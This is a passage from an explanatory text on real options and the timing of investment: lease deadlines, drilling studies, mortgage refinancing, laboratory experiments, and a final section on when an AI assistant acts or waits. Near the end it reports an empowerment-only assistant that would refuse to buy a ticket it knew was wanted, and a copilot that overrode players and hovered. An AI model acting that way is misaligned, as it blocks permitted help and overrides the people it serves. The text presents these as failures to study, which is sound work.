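A firm should therefore lower its trigger if rivals can take the opportunity itself. If they can only lower the price, the firm may be able to keep the standard trigger, as long as it doesn't also count on the high profits that the formula gives for a firm without rivals.

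### Deadlines

As an option's fixed expiry date approaches, less time remains for news to arrive, so the trigger falls. The next table is for a project that costs $100, with interest and payout rates of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent. The figures are rounded to the nearest $5.

| Time left | Trigger |
|---|---|
| No deadline | $200 |
| 5 years | $175 |
| 1 year | $145 |
| 3 months | $125 |
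| 1 month | $115 |
| None | $100 |

Most of the fall in the threshold comes near the deadline. A manager with five years left can nearly ignore the deadline, but one who still insists on $200 with a month to go will probably lose a worthwhile project.

As the deadline nears, the trigger falls smoothly to the cost only if the payout rate is at least as high as the interest rate. If the payout rate were 2 percent, the firm would save money by waiting whenever the project was worth less than $200, so it should wait until the last day and then build if the value is above $100.

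Oil and gas leases show what deadlines do in practice. In the United States, a drilling company usually has a few years to drill a well on a landowner's property, and loses the lease if it doesn't. One producing well keeps the lease in force for as long as it produces, and the company can drill more wells later. *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) studies the Haynesville Shale in Louisiana, where 92 percent of leases ran for three years before any extension.

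Drilling rose sharply just before the first leases in an area expired. Many leases let the company pay for a two-year extension, and drilling rose again, by less, when those extensions ended. The gas price peaked in early 2008, but drilling didn't peak until about two years later, shortly before many leases were due to expire. Drilling also rose before expiry where the company had no other drilling areas nearby, so the rise wasn't just a response to what the company had learned or planned in neighboring areas.

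Of the 712 areas where companies drilled, 74 percent had only one well. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimate that some of the wells drilled just before a deadline were expected to lose money. Drilling them could still be rational, because the first well also secured the right to drill others with no deadline. A firm facing a deadline can therefore have reason to act at an expected loss if a small action is enough to keep a larger option.

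Such deadlines partly correct the drilling delays caused by royalties. The landowner typically takes 20 to 25 percent of the revenue as a royalty without paying any of the drilling cost. A firm that keeps only 75 percent of a project's value would raise its trigger from $200 to $267, and so drill later. In Herrnstadt and colleagues' simulations, a deadline on its own reduced the total gain to the company and the landowner, but combining it with a 25 percent royalty recovered 7.3 percent of the gain lost to the royalty.

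The deadline recovered so little because it sped up only the first well, and because royalties also lead companies to use too little water when they fracture the rock. In a simulation without these two complications, which is closer to conventional drilling, it recovered 42.6 percent.

### Building time

Bar-Ilan and Strange found in 1996 that uncertainty can hasten investment when a project takes a long time to build. Suppose a widget factory takes a year to build. The firm pays $100 to start and $700 to finish a year later, when the factory opens and sells its first widget. The interest rate is 10 percent. The firm will learn the permanent widget price just before it pays the $700, and can abandon the factory then. If it waits to learn the price before starting, the factory will open a year later than if it starts now.

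| Widget price next year | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for certain | **$264** | $240 |
| $150 or $50, equally likely | $332 | **$347** |
| $200 or $0, equally likely | **$582** | $574 |

With no uncertainty, the firm should start now, because waiting would only delay the project. With moderate uncertainty, it should wait, because starting now has a 50% chance of wasting the first $100. With even more uncertainty, it should start now. It still can't lose more than $100 by starting, but if the price turns out to be $200, a firm that waited would miss a year of very profitable sales.

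When building takes time, the size of the good news affects the decision, unlike in Bernanke's model. A firm that can build instantly loses nothing next year by having waited, since it can begin selling as soon as it sees a high price. If there is a construction delay, only a firm that has already started building can do that.

*Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* finds a similar pattern in a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. More uncertainty always discourages investment when the building time is short, but when it is long enough, the profit at which the firm should invest rises and then falls as uncertainty increases. The possibility of abandoning a project matters here, and *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* values it as an extra option that the delay creates. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, the firm also chooses how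 much to build. If the building time is long enough and the discount rate is zero, it should choose the same date and size as it would without uncertainty.

### Pilots and other small steps

The $100 that starts the factory is a small commitment that keeps a larger choice open. Small steps can also reveal information that waiting wouldn't, as exploratory drilling does. Crouzet and Eberly (2026) show that more uncertainty can increase investment in such cases. With more uncertainty, for example, a drug company can profit more from a drug that succeeds, and it can still abandon one that fails its trials.

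A small step can also improve the firm's ability to use the larger investment later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, compares deploying AI throughout the business now, running a limited pilot, and waiting. Deployment costs 2 units and cannot be undone. It pays off at once, but the company's system may benefit only partly from later improvements in AI. A pilot costs 0.12 units and earns nothing directly, but it teaches the company how to use AI.

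In Tewari's model, the yearly benefit of AI is the company's skill at using it multiplied by the quality of the AI. The company starts with a skill of 0.8, and AI has a quality of 1 today. Deployment next year is worthwhile only if the yearly benefit reaches at least 2. If the company simply waits, its skill stays at 0.8, so the quality must reach 2.5. A pilot raises its skill to 1.2, so a quality of about 1.67 is enough.

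| Expected AI quality next year | Share of improvement captured by deploying now | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | **0.054** | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | **0.117** | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | **0.358** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | **0.726** | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | **0.947** | 0.726 | 0.160 |

The pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the value it adds to next year's decision. When the expected quality is 1.8, the company should be willing to pay up to 0.223 for the pilot, almost twice its price. At 1.4, the company shouldn't pay more than 0.017, because it would probably not deploy even with the extra skill.

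The pilot is the best choice only if it is also better than deploying now, which depends on how easily the company could upgrade its system. At an expected quality of 1.8, deploying now is better if the system captures at least 48 percent of future improvement. At 2.4, it has to capture at least 73 percent. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but can also be a reason to delay full deployment, because the company has more to gain from choosing its system later.

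Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate what pilots are worth to real companies. The model assumes that the company has no competitors and knows how much a pilot will teach it. In the model, even an impressive demonstration has no value if it teaches the company nothing it can reuse. Tewari adds that a company should decide in advance what result would lead it to deploy or give up, because a pilot without such a rule can become a permanent expense.

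### Entry and exit

A firm that can close its factory may also gain by postponing the closure. Dixit showed that such a firm should have one trigger for entering a market and a lower one for leaving it.

Suppose it costs $100 to open a factory that makes one widget a year at a running cost of $10. Closing is free, but reopening costs another $100. The interest rate is 4 percent, and the widget price has a volatility of 20 percent and no expected growth. A firm that ignored the value of waiting would open at any price above $14, which covers the running cost and the interest on $100, and close at any price below $10. The best policy is to open when the price rises to about $24.60 and close when it falls to about $6.10.

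At any price between those two, the firm should keep doing whatever it is already doing. If the price rises from $12 to $25 and then falls back to $12, a firm that was closed at the start will be open at the end. Economists call this lasting effect of a temporary change hysteresis. It makes sense for the firm to keep operating at $8, below its running cost, because if it closed, it would have to pay $100 to reopen the factory.

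Even a small cost creates a wide range of inaction, as in Davis and Cairns's example of a 2 percent loss on resale. If it cost only $1 to open, the firm should open at about $11.60 and close at about $8.70.

### Unknown probabilities

All these calculations assume that the firm knows how likely each outcome is. Economists call a situation ambiguous when the probabilities are unknown. Miao and Wang show that, for someone who judges each plan by its worst case, ambiguity can delay the exercise of an option if it mainly concerns what happens after acting, and can hasten exercise if it mainly concerns what happens while waiting.

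The original widget firm illustrates the first case. If the chance of a high price is 90 percent, building now is worth $700 and waiting is worth $695, so the firm should build. Suppose it knows only that the chance is between 80 and 100 percent. At 80 percent, building now is worth $600 and waiting is worth $618, so a firm that judges by the worst case will wait. Ambiguity lowers the worst-case value of both plans, but it lowers the value of building now by more, because a firm that waits can choose not to build if the price is low.

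Now suppose another company offers the firm $350 for its right to build. With a 50 percent chance of a high price, waiting is worth $386, so the firm should refuse. If the chance could be anything from 40 to 60 percent, waiting could be worth as little as $309, while the $350 is certain, so a cautious firm will sell at once.

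## How people and firms act too early or too late

To show that someone acted at the wrong time, a researcher has to know the right time. Laboratory experimenters can calculate the best rule for when to act because they choose the probabilities. Researchers studying real firms and households have to estimate that rule, and if their estimate is wrong, they can mistake a well-timed decision for one made too early or too late.

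### Students who learned to wait

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, gave laboratory subjects a version of McDonald and Siegel's problem. A project's value fluctuated randomly but tended to rise, and the opportunity to invest could vanish at any moment. Subjects who invested in time earned the project's value minus a fixed cost. The best rule is again to invest once the value reaches a trigger, set at a markup over the cost.

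*A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that 69 subjects played 80 periods each, in conditions where the best markup was low, medium or high. When it was low, they invested on average at values close to the best trigger. In the medium and high conditions they invested too early, although they waited for higher values when the best trigger was higher. By the last 20 periods, they were approaching the best trigger in those conditions too.

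The subjects reacted too weakly to differences in volatility and in the risk of the opportunity expiring. In a preemption experiment by the same researchers, students also seem to have added about the same markup whatever their cost. Someone who habitually adds a small markup will do well when waiting is worth little but will invest too early when it is worth a lot.

Oprea and colleagues also modeled how subjects learned from regret over investing too early or waiting until the opportunity vanished. Subjects adjusted reliably after investing too early. Their reactions to missed opportunities were stronger on average, but varied much more from person to person. Simulated subjects who learn this way end up close to the best trigger without ever calculating it. However, they need a lot of practice with the same problem, and few firms make similar investments 80 times.

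### Gas wells in Oklahoma

Drilling companies come closer than most to having that practice. In Oklahoma, as in Louisiana, one producing well keeps a lease in force, so a company can drill more wells on the same square mile whenever it likes, often for 20 to 40 years. The standard trigger formula is a reasonable approximation when the deadline is that distant.

*Real Option Exercise* (Décaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2017) studies 819 of these options in one shale field between 2005 and 2015. Companies had exercised 306 of them by the end of that period. For each option, the paper predicts the new well's output from that of the first well, and takes the expected gas price and its volatility from the futures market. It assumes a discount rate of 10 percent. A well cost $4.8 million on average.

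In this 2017 draft, companies waited an average of 22 months and then drilled at an average NPV of $1.25 million, when the option was worth $2.60 million. By this calculation, they gave up 52 percent of the option's value. Under other assumptions, the loss ranged from 32.5 to 76.2 percent.

These percentages are probably too high, because the draft also describes the 52 percent as the gap between the NPV at which companies drilled and the NPV at the trigger. That gap is usually larger than the loss. In the earlier example with a trigger of $200, a firm that invests at $150 gets half the NPV it would get at the trigger, but it loses only 11 percent, because it gives up an option worth $56 for a gain of $50. If $2.60 million is the NPV at the trigger, the trigger formula implies that a company about to drill the average well held an option worth about $1.47 million and lost about 15 percent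 of that by drilling early.

In their later 2018 draft, Décaire and colleagues still conclude that companies seem to drill early compared with standard models, but the abstract omits the 52 percent figure. So does the abstract of their 2020 article, whose main finding is that neighbors' drilling affects a company's timing as much as volatility does. The figure is therefore a draft estimate from one gas field, and a poor basis for saying that firms in general waste half the value of their options.

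The companies did respond to gas prices and volatility as the theory predicts. In the 2017 draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in gas price volatility made a company 28.5 percent less likely to drill in a given month, and a $1 rise in the gas price made it 11 percent more likely to. Interest rates had no consistent effect, which also fits the theory, since they can move the trigger either way.

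### Texas drillers and gold miners

Kellogg (2010) found in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* that oil companies in Texas responded to volatility about as much as they should in theory. The main sample was 1,150 wells drilled between 1993 and 2003 in old fields, each operated by a single company. Many of these companies were small, and the typical one drilled only one well in the sample. They could hardly have learned by repeating the decision within the sample, although they may well have had experience elsewhere.

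Kellogg measured expected volatility from the prices of options on oil futures, which reflect traders' expectations. When Kellogg used past price movements instead, the companies' response to volatility looked weaker and the estimate was less precise. Past movements predict future ones relatively poorly, so a researcher who relied on them might have wrongly concluded that the companies were ignoring volatility.

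Kellogg's finding that companies respond correctly to volatility is compatible with the finding that the Oklahoma companies drill too early. Kellogg tested how much drilling changes when volatility changes, while Décaire and colleagues compared a calculated trigger with the value at which companies drill. A company that always drilled at 80 percent of the best trigger would adjust to volatility in the right proportion and still drill too early every time.

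Decisions to close mines also partly follow the theory. In *When Are Real Options Exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (2002) tracked 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 and found that a real options model described their openings and closings well. But closings also depended on company-specific managerial factors that the model leaves out.

### Why companies might drill early

Each square mile in the Oklahoma field has eight others around it, often leased by competitors. In the 2017 draft, each adjacent square mile where a competitor exercised its option to drill made a company 29.8 percent more likely to drill its own. The company can learn from public records how deep the neighbor's well went and how the neighbor fractured the rock, and the decision to drill suggests that the neighbor thinks the rock is good. A race for the same gas doesn't explain the increase, because shale holds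 gas so tightly that a well has little effect on the next square mile.

A company that learns new information may be right to raise its estimate of what its own well is worth. A researcher who estimates that value from the company's first well alone would then wrongly conclude that the company drilled too early.

Neighbors might also drill at the same time because they share good rock. To separate the two explanations, the 2018 draft uses the fact that companies tend to drill the best projects on their own lists first. A site's position on its owner's list affects when the owner drills there, and should affect the company next door only through that timing. Companies still responded to drilling explained by this ranking, but only when the wells were on adjoining land and the neighbor was experienced in the field. Even so, the 2017 draft cautions that neighbors probably account for only part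 of the early drilling.

Neighbors can also be a reason to wait. Décaire and Wittry (2022), in *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, studied 8,725 drilling options in Oklahoma and Louisiana. A company was 13 percent less likely to drill at any given time when competitors held one standard deviation more undrilled options nearby, apparently because it hoped to learn from their wells first. Companies waited less for their neighbors when their own cost of capital was high or the well already looked very profitable, as the theory predicts.

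To check that the neighbors caused the delay, Décaire and Wittry used land grants from the 1800s. Ownership is still more fragmented in areas that the government divided among many settlers. A company has to negotiate with more landowners there, so competitors are more likely to get some of the surrounding leases. The delays were also longer in these areas.

Waiting for neighbors improved the choice and design of wells enough to make them 8.3 percent more valuable, but the delay cost about 7.4 percent, so the companies roughly broke even. The effect on the whole area was larger, since the companies were partly waiting for each other. Where ownership of the options was one standard deviation less concentrated, companies exercised 19 percent fewer over the period. Combined with the earlier findings, this suggests that companies wait a long time for someone to drill, then rush to drill once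 someone does.

A manager might drill to convince shareholders that the company's land is as good as its neighbors', even if waiting would be more profitable. Economists call this an agency problem because the manager acts for the shareholders but has different interests. The 2017 draft could not rule out this explanation. However, the finding that companies follow only experienced competitors fits learning better, because a manager concerned only with reputation would have reason to copy any conspicuous competitor.

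**Present bias.** People often give extra weight to a reward they can have today. They may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 101 days to one in 100. Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, added this bias to the problem of when to invest and found that its effect depends on how the investment pays out.

Suppose a developer can put up a building and sell it for a gain of $60,000 now, $80,000 next year or $110,000 the year after. Ordinary interest is zero, but the developer values any future gain at 70 percent of its size, however far off it is. Today it seems best to wait two years, because 70 percent of $110,000 is $77,000. But next year the developer will compare $80,000 at once with $77,000, and sell. A developer who doesn't foresee this will wait and end up with $80,000. One who does foresee it will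 act even earlier and take the $60,000, because waiting would mean selling next year, which is worth only $56,000 today.

The bias has the opposite effect when the cost comes first and the income arrives over many years. A landlord who must spend $100,000 today on a building whose rents are worth $130,000 will value those rents at $91,000 and put off building. Building next year looks attractive, because the landlord discounts the cost as well as the rents. But next year the landlord will face the same choice and put off building again.

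A gas well earns income over several years, so present bias should make companies drill late. Grenadier and Wang also think that companies with professional managers are less prone to it than individual entrepreneurs. Present bias is therefore a poor explanation for the Oklahoma wells, though it may apply to developers who build to sell.

The calculated trigger may be too high, for example if gas prices tend to return to a normal level. Décaire and colleagues report varying their assumptions about the depletion rate, operating costs, the discount rate, taxes and royalties, but not volatility, which has a large effect on the trigger. On the other hand, they assumed that only the price was uncertain. If companies were also unsure how much gas they could extract, the options may have been worth more than they estimated in the draft.

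Companies tended to drill once a well's internal rate of return reached 18 percent, which is similar to the hurdle rates that McDonald found could work well. If a project pays a constant income forever and investors require a 10 percent return, an 18 percent hurdle rate is equivalent to waiting until the project is worth 1.8 times its cost. But the output of these wells falls by about 27 percent a year, so for them the same hurdle rate is equivalent to waiting for a value of only 1.22 times the cost. A company that uses one hurdle rate for everything could therefore wait long enough on its long-lived projects but drill its wells too early.

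### Doors that disappear

People can also give up too much to avoid committing themselves. Shin and Ariely tested this in *Keeping doors open* (2004) with a computer game. Players had 100 clicks to use across three rooms. Each click inside a room paid a random amount of money, but switching rooms used up a click and paid nothing. In one version, all three doors stayed available, while in another, each unused door shrank with every click and disappeared for good after 15.

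Players moved between rooms more often when the doors could disappear. In three of the four experiments the rooms paid the same on average, so a player could do no better than choose one and stay there. Players still switched more when they had information about the payoffs, more experience or a clearer view of the costs. The last experiment suggested that they kept doors open because they disliked losing them, rather than for flexibility.

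Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people a harder version with nine doors and 300 clicks. To keep all nine doors available, a player would have to spend at least nine of every 15 clicks on opening them. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, having so many doors did not make players more willing to give some up. When the rooms all paid the same and the doors could disappear, players still switched about four times in the last ten clicks, even though an open door was almost worthless by then.

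Players behaved more sensibly when the rooms differed in value. When some rooms gave an average of 1 point a click, some 3 and some 5, players found the better rooms and let most of the others go, typically keeping one to three doors, compared with four to six when the rooms were equally good. Each condition had only eight players, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that people cling to options mainly when they can't tell which is best.

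Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, asked whether switching might be reasonable given what players believe. They had 63 students play slot machines in three imaginary casinos, with three rooms in each and 100 clicks per casino. They told the students that payoffs rose the longer someone stayed in one casino, fell in another, and remained constant in the third. Each machine's average payoff actually remained constant in all three.

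In the casino with supposedly stable machines, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. Each switch lost a player about 55 points, so the 3.4 extra switches lost nearly 190 points, or a little over 3 percent of what a player could expect to earn by staying in one room. The extra switching didn't help players find better machines.

Players switched most when they expected machines to get worse, and the threat of losing a room also increased switching most in that casino. This makes sense, because someone whose machine is getting worse will need another, whereas someone learning a language or an instrument gains by sticking with it. Neth and colleagues conclude that keeping options open may be a sensible habit that people carry into situations where it doesn't help. But the threat still increased switching in the other two casinos, where players had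 no reason to expect their machine to get worse.

### Mortgages that nobody refinances

A household with a fixed-rate mortgage holds a real option. When interest rates fall, it can pay a fee to replace its loan with a cheaper one. Waiting might bring an even lower rate, so the household should refinance only when the saving reaches a trigger somewhat above the fee.

Many households go far past that point. The NBER's *Borrowers Forgo Billions through Failure to Refinance Mortgages* summarizes research by Keys, Pope and Pope on US borrowers in December 2010. About 20 percent of the households that apparently could have refinanced, and would have gained from it, had not. The median household that didn't refinance would have saved $160 a month, with a present value of about $11,500 over the life of the loan. The total loss was about $5.4 billion. Rates then fell further, but two years later 40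 percent of these households still hadn't refinanced, according to BYU News.

American lenders may reject borrowers who have poor credit or owe more than their home is worth, and researchers can't always identify them. Denmark is a better test of whether households wait too long, because borrowers there can refinance despite these problems if they don't take out cash, and they can add the fee to the loan. Danish households are slow to refinance too.

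*Sources of Inaction in Household Finance* (Andersen, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two reasons why households are slow to refinance their mortgages. Some find refinancing such a nuisance that they act only for a large saving. Others rarely check whether they could save anything. When rates drop sharply, the first group responds quickly because the saving is now large enough, but the second responds slowly whatever the size of the saving.

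Danish households often pass up a large saving from refinancing and later refinance for a smaller one. Effort alone can't explain this if it stays the same, because a household that didn't think the larger saving was worth the effort wouldn't accept the smaller one. Andersen, Campbell and colleagues found that middle-aged and wealthy households behaved more as if their time were valuable. Older, poorer and less educated households were less likely to consider refinancing, and saved less as a result.

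In *Are People Systematically Inactive Across Financial Decisions?*, Andersen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same people are slow in every financial decision. They combined Danish records on mortgages and pensions from a period when mortgage rates fell and the government cut tax relief on some pension contributions. Four out of five borrowers with a clear reason to refinance didn't do so in the year the reason arose, and 55 percent didn't at any time in the years studied. Failing to act cost about 3 percent of a year's disposable income in the first year alone.

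But people who ignored the mortgage incentive were about as likely as anyone else to respond to the pension incentive. Persistent differences between people explained at most 3 percent of the variation in inaction across these two decisions, compared with about 35 percent across two similar pension reforms. So few people may procrastinate about everything, and a person's record with one kind of decision is a poor guide to another. Rich and poor households can still differ on average, even though age, income, education and similar facts explain less than 5 percent of the variation between individuals.

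Experience with a particular kind of decision seems to affect how people make it later. Yoon (2025), in *Barriers to Reentry*, compared US borrowers whose first mortgage was slow to arrange with those whose first mortgage went more smoothly, using nearly random delays caused by loan officers' workloads. A delay of 60 days or more reduced borrowers' later refinancing by 16 to 24 percent a quarter. Such delays were more common for minority and low-income borrowers.

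Some homeowners appear to have failed to refinance only because studies used the wrong benchmark. Kiefer, Kiefer and Mayock (2025), in *Transaction costs, mortgage rate heterogeneity, and the failure to refinance*, point out that earlier studies usually assumed the same fees and interest rates for everyone. But fees vary widely between US states, and lenders charge some borrowers more than others. When they allowed for these differences, failure to refinance was less common than earlier studies had reported, especially among borrowers with poor credit or little home equity.

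The best trigger also depends on how often a borrower checks rates. Suppose refinancing now would save $2,000 a year. A borrower who checks every month and holds out for a better rate loses about $170 before checking again, while one who checks every five years loses $10,000. The second borrower should therefore accept a smaller saving when they do check. *Optimal Mortgage Refinancing with Inattention* models borrowers who check only occasionally. The model can account for almost all the cases in which borrowers refinance too slowly, and many of those in which they seem to refinance too soon.

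### Too much information and too little

The urn game produced both errors. Descamps and colleagues had 162 students play 80 rounds each. Each student faced only one of the three ball prices. Students bought fewer balls at higher prices, but they still bought too many expensive balls and too few cheap ones, which cost them 10 to 25 percent of what they could have earned.

This resembles Oprea and colleagues' experiment, in which participants responded only weakly to volatility and the risk of expiry. People seem to have a sense of how long it is reasonable to wait and to adjust it too little, so they can act too early in some settings and too late in others.

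Details of the game may have contributed. A new ball appeared every two seconds until the student stopped, so at $1 a ball, hesitating for four seconds cost $2. When balls were cheap, following the best rule took a long time. Waiting for a lead of six instead of three added $1.26 to the average payoff of a round but took about 17 more balls, or 34 seconds. The experimenters paid each student for only one of the 80 rounds, so the extra half minute was worth less than 2 cents on average, and a student who preferred to finish sooner was not obviously making a mistake.

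With practice, students came closer to the best rule when balls were expensive, and at the highest price they ended up quite close to it. They improved less when balls were cheap, perhaps because a wrong guess after a few balls looks like bad luck, which made it hard to notice that they had drawn too few.

### Recognizing each error

An observer can rarely identify an error from a single decision, because the decision-maker may have known something the observer doesn't. Patterns over several decisions are more informative, but most have an innocent explanation that is worth checking first.

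| Pattern | Likely error | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Invests as soon as NPV is positive, although the choice could wait | Too early | Is there a deadline, or a rival who could take the opportunity? |
| Uses the same markup when volatility is high as when it is low | Too early when volatility is high | Did the decision-maker expect volatility to last? |
| Acts soon after a competitor does | Too early | Did the competitor's action reveal anything useful? |
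| Pays to preserve options that it never uses | Too late | Is the current choice likely to get worse? |
| Ignores large savings as often as small ones | Too late, from not looking | Would fees or a lender's rules cancel the saving? |
| Responds to large savings but not to moderate ones | Too late, from overestimating the effort | How valuable is the decision-maker's time? |
| Buys about as much information whatever it costs | Too early when it is cheap, too late when it is expensive | Does gathering it take time as well as money? |

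Asking the decision-maker can also help. Someone with a good reason to wait should be able to say what news would change the decision and roughly when it will arrive, but a borrower who hasn't looked at mortgage rates for three years can't. Someone who has just acted should be able to say what another month of waiting would have cost. A company that drills whenever a well clears its hurdle rate may never have asked.

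## A stopping rule for an assistant that keeps a person's options open

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book travel to a conference but doesn't say whether they want to arrive Thursday night or Friday morning. The tickets are nonrefundable. The assistant can buy a Thursday ticket now or wait until the person's plans become clearer.

This decision has the same parts as a decision to invest. The assistant exercises the option when it helps with one goal in a way that closes off others, here by buying a ticket. While it waits, the person goes without that help, which is the payout forgone. Waiting can be worthwhile because it may bring evidence of what the person wants.

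### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an invented illustration, not a published result. An assistant's best guess about a person's goal is right with probability p. Helping with the right goal is worth G to the person, and helping with the wrong one makes them worse off by L. Each period of delay lowers the total value by c. In each period, the goal becomes clear with probability h. The assistant can also leave the matter to the person, which is worth zero.

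Acting now is worth

pG − (1 − p)L.

If the assistant waits until the goal is clear, it will give the right help, but only after an average of 1/h periods. Waiting is therefore worth

G − c/h.

Acting is better than waiting if

1 − p < c / [h(G + L)].

This is Bernanke's rule of thumb again. The assistant should act if the cost of delay, c, exceeds the chance that next period's news will reveal a mistake, h(1 − p), multiplied by the size of the mistake, G + L. The size is G + L because the person suffers the harm of the wrong help and misses the benefit of the right help.

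Suppose G is 10, L is 20 and c is 1. If h is 50 percent, the wait lasts two periods on average and is worth 8, so the assistant should act only if it is more than 93 percent confident. If h is 20 percent, waiting is worth 5 and the required confidence falls to 83 percent.

If h is only 5 percent, waiting is worse than leaving the matter to the person, because the wait would last 20 periods on average and cost 20, for help worth 10. The formula's threshold of 33 percent is therefore misleading. The assistant should instead compare acting with doing nothing, and act only if p exceeds L/(G + L), or 67 percent. Below that, it should hand the decision back immediately. With these numbers, waiting can be worthwhile only if h is above 10 percent.

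If delay costs nothing, c is zero and the assistant should wait until it is certain, however slowly the news arrives.

The next table varies L, the loss from wrong help, and keeps the other numbers the same. In the last row, L is −5 because the person can exchange a wrong ticket and still end up 5 better off.

| Cost of wrong help (L) | Act above this confidence if h = 50% | If h = 20% | If h = 5% |
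|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| 20 | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | 87% | 67% | 33% |
| 0 | 80% | 50% | Any |
| −5 | 60% | Any | Any |

When a mistake is easy to correct, the assistant can therefore act on much less evidence. At 70 percent confidence and an h of 20 percent, it should wait if a wrong ticket costs 20 but buy at once if it costs 5. Even when wrong help does no harm, the assistant may have reason to wait, because a wrong choice can use up the person's chance of getting the right one.

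The rule assumes that a right guess is as likely to be confirmed in any hour as a wrong guess is to be corrected, so an hour without news leaves the assistant's confidence unchanged. If waiting is best now, it will still be best an hour later. This no longer holds if the assistant announces that it is about to buy the Thursday ticket and the person objects only if that is wrong, because silence is then evidence that the guess is right. If the person has a 50 percent chance of noticing the announcement each hour, the assistant's confidence rises from 70 percent to 82 percent after one silent hour, 90 percent after two and 95 percent after three. The threshold is still 93 percent, so the assistant should buy the ticket after three silent hours.

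The assistant can get new information by asking the person a question, but doing so interrupts them. If an interruption lowers the person's payoff by 1 and they always answer immediately, the assistant should ask whenever its confidence is below 97 percent.

### Assistants that don't infer the goal

The rule is only as good as the assistant's estimate of p. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that people may not know their goals, may pursue them badly and may change them. They argue that even a slightly wrong estimate of what someone wants can lead an assistant to do harm. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, add that different goals can explain the same behavior. An assistant might therefore observe someone for a long time without learning which goal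 is the real one.

These researchers propose that an assistant should not try to infer the goal at all. It should increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens to them next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as

max I(A; S),

where A is the person's next few actions, S is the state they end up in, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that A reveals about S. The maximum is over all the ways in which the person could choose their actions. If someone can reliably reach any one of k different outcomes, their empowerment is log₂ k, which is 2 bits for four outcomes and zero for one.

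*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. The robot maximizes the person's empowerment by opening the fourth door and one of the two that lead to the same place. It doesn't need to know where the person wants to go.

In a simulation comparing this approach with goal inference, four heavy blocks surrounded a person at the center of a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. The table shows the results of 100 trials, with steps averaged over the successful ones.

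| Assistant | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the real one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither of them real | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated person then stood beside the block and did nothing, so the assistant got no more evidence and never corrected its mistake. In the illustrative rule, the wrong help also reduced h to zero. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure, but it took almost twice as long as goal inference when the candidate goals included the real one.

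### Why empowerment alone never justifies acting

While both tickets are available, the traveler has one bit of empowerment. Buying either ticket reduces it to zero, so an assistant rewarded only for the options it leaves open would never buy a ticket. It is like the holder of a perpetual option with a payout rate of zero, who loses nothing by waiting. Even if it were certain that the traveler wanted to go on Thursday, it would refuse to buy, because its objective includes neither the cost of delay nor the benefit of the trip. It would still help in ways that open up options, such as moving blocks out of the way.

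Du and colleagues saw this problem in Lunar Lander, a computer game where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. They gave players an AI copilot that could change their commands but couldn't see the site. They trained the copilot with a reward for successful landings, and one version also got a bonus for empowerment, which they approximated by how widely the spacecraft's final position varied in random simulations. In a study with 20 people, players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the bonus and 17 percent without it, because the bonus led the copilot to keep the spacecraft steadier. But when the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode players who were trying to land and hovered instead, which kept every landing site within reach.

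Myers and colleagues developed a version called effective empowerment. It measures how much a person's current action influences later states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. It gives less weight to the distant future, which favors an assistant that responds quickly, but the assistant still gets no reward when the person achieves a goal.

If the assistant looks far enough ahead, increasing effective empowerment provably raises a lower bound on how well people do on average. The proof assumes that a person's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that the person can eventually reach any state. The first assumption fits an assistant that knows nothing about what the person wants. Once the evidence favors one goal, the guarantee no longer applies.

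Some goals also require people to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and then have fewer choices for vacations. An assistant that acted only to keep their options open might discourage them from having children.

### Stopping at real choices

Later designs give the assistant a reason to act. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to an AI model that suggests code while a person programs. They wanted to prevent a common annoyance, in which the assistant writes a long block of code based on a wrong assumption and the programmer has to repair it. The assistant could ask what the programmer intends, but questions interrupt the programmer.

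Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write whatever is predictable and stop when the programmer has a real choice. It uses a collection of existing programs and works as follows:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how likely the rest of the program is, given only the code before the cut.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability is above a fixed threshold.
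4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 95, 97, 90 and 50 percent, each given the code before it. The first three have a combined probability of 83 percent, and adding the fourth lowers it to 41 percent. The assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

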